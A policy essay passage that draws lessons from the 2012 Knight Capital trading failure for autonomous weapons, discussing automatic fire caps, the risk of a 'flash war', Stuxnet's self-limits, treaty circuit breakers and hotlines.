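The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges until the whole order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, that server ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when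 an order was complete.

The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight's staff had several chances to stop it:

- From 8:01 am, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Nobody acted on them, because staff did not generally read that type of message.
- Soon after the opening, senior staff saw an unusually large holding building up. But their monitoring tool gave no alarm, did not display the firm's limits and ran late when trading was heavy.
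- Staff then looked for the fault while the program was still trading. In one attempt at a repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system. The firm lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading, so the time staff spent on diagnosis was very expensive. Disconnecting the system first would have cost Knight some business, but staff could have done it without understanding the fault.

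An automatic limit would have worked even faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but nothing enforced it. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second, and even an enforced limit of $100 million would have stopped the program within a minute.

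Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The Army had similarly failed to act on the false missile tracks that a Patriot battery saw in Jordan before the 2003 war.

### What carries over to weapons?

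An exchange can halt every trader at once, so nobody can trade against a halted trader, whereas missiles can still hit a ship that has stopped firing. Exchanges can also cancel bad trades afterwards, but the destruction of an airliner is permanent.

The closest military equivalent to a market-wide halt came after the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, when the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission. It could do that because the batteries and the jets they endangered belonged to the same coalition, but enemies have no common commander to give such an order.

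A navy can learn more from Knight's failure, because it can limit its own machines without anyone else's agreement. One equivalent of a trading limit would be a cap on automatic shots, so that after eight launches in two minutes, for example, the ship would need a person's approval to continue. This would limit the harm from a badly written rule or a burst of false tracks. But an enemy who knew about the cap could send eight cheap drones first and the missiles afterwards, so the captain would have to set it above the largest attack the ship was likely to face. Even a low cap would not prevent the ship from shooting down a first airliner, because that takes only one missile.

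Shutting down automation can also be dangerous when many operators do it at once. In 2010, each firm that shut down its programs acted sensibly for itself, but together the shutdowns removed the buyers that everyone needed. Similarly, if ships that depend on each other for protection run the same software and all leave automatic mode when the same data link fails, the group could lose its automatic defences at once.

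### Could there be a flash war?

Scharre fears that the automated weapons of two rivals could start a "flash war", much as trading programs can cause a flash crash. Each side's machines would respond to the other's under rules that seem reasonable on their own, and the fighting could spread before people understood what was happening. In Foreign Policy (2018) he added that battlefields lack the market's fail-safes. Heather Roff, a researcher who shares the concern, worries most about networks of weapons. Her example is two autonomous patrols on the India-Pakistan border, each connected to other systems and permitted to escalate in self-defence.

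Bradford Tousley, then an office director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, accepted the comparison with trading and said "there's no 'time out' in the military". But he was not worried about a flash war, because missiles, ships and aircraft take time to travel. He said even a hypersonic weapon might take 20 minutes to fly 700 miles.

That example is somewhat generous. At five times the speed of sound, the usual threshold for a hypersonic weapon, the flight would take about 12 minutes. Officers could still check the warning and call their superiors in that time. But rival ships in the same strait may have only seconds, so Tousley's reply is much stronger for long-range attacks than for close encounters.

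Computers made single trades in milliseconds during the flash crash, but the steep fall lasted about four and a half minutes. Although thousands of people were watching, a computer triggered the pause. A military crisis that lasted several minutes could likewise be too fast for governments, even if each crew had time to think.

How quickly fighting escalates depends on what triggers each reply, so missile flight time doesn't necessarily slow the decisions to fire. Suppose two ships 60 km apart have missiles that fly 1 km per second. If each ship fires back only when a missile arrives, three successive volleys take three minutes. If each fires as soon as it detects the other's launch, all three volleys could be in the air within seconds, before the first missile lands.

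No flash war has happened so far. Scharre lists several cases in which a state shot down another's drone without starting a wider fight. He suggests that these incidents didn't escalate partly because nobody seriously disputed whose airspace it was, and he thinks disputed territory would be more dangerous. When China flew a drone over islands that Japan also claims, Japan said it would shoot down drones that entered its territory, and China replied that it would treat doing so as an act of war.

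Tousley made an exception for electronic warfare and cyber operations, where harm can occur within milliseconds. People can hardly intervene at that speed, so they have to set limits beforehand. Stuxnet, a computer worm that probably sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had three such limits. It did nothing on computers without the right industrial equipment, each copy could spread by USB drive to at most three other machines, and all copies were set to erase themselves on 24 June 2012.

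Stuxnet still infected more than 100,000 computers, even with a limit of three per copy. If every copy reached three new machines, the eleventh generation alone would number about 177,000. Knight's trading limits had a related gap, since the firm limited some accounts and trading groups but didn't cap the total. For both kinds of fast automation, a limit on the total is safer than a limit on each step.

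### Agreed pauses and hotlines

Some writers want rivals to agree by treaty to build circuit breakers into their weapons. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, autonomous weapons and AI decision aids on all sides would pause or scale back offensive action. Their sensors would keep working so that commanders could see what was happening.

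The essay acknowledges two serious objections. War has no central authority to trigger the pause, and an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying below the limit. The essay responds to the second objection that a defender may have to accept a short-term defeat to avoid a wider war. A government might agree to that in peacetime, but it would have a strong reason to disable the circuit breaker once its own troops were losing.

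It would also be hard to check whether a state had switched it off. The essay cites the international organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent. Inspectors can count chemical stocks and watch their destruction, but a state could change its weapons' software minutes after the inspectors left.

A battlefield breaker could also have a magnet effect. A commander who expects a pause has a reason to seize ground just before it begins, as a trader sells before a halt. A narrower agreement would avoid some of these problems. For instance, two states could agree to withdraw their uncrewed patrols from a disputed border after any shot. Each side could see for itself whether the other had complied, and neither would have to give up defending its cities or ships.

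Hotlines require less trust, because each government keeps control of its own weapons. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A leader can use one to explain that a launch was an accident, but only after learning about the launch and reaching someone at the other end with the authority to hold back. That might be possible during a 12-minute flight. In an exchange between two nearby ships, the call would probably come after the first missiles had hit. A hotline would be more useful if each side had also capped its own automatic fire, because the caps could hold back further shots while the two governments talked.
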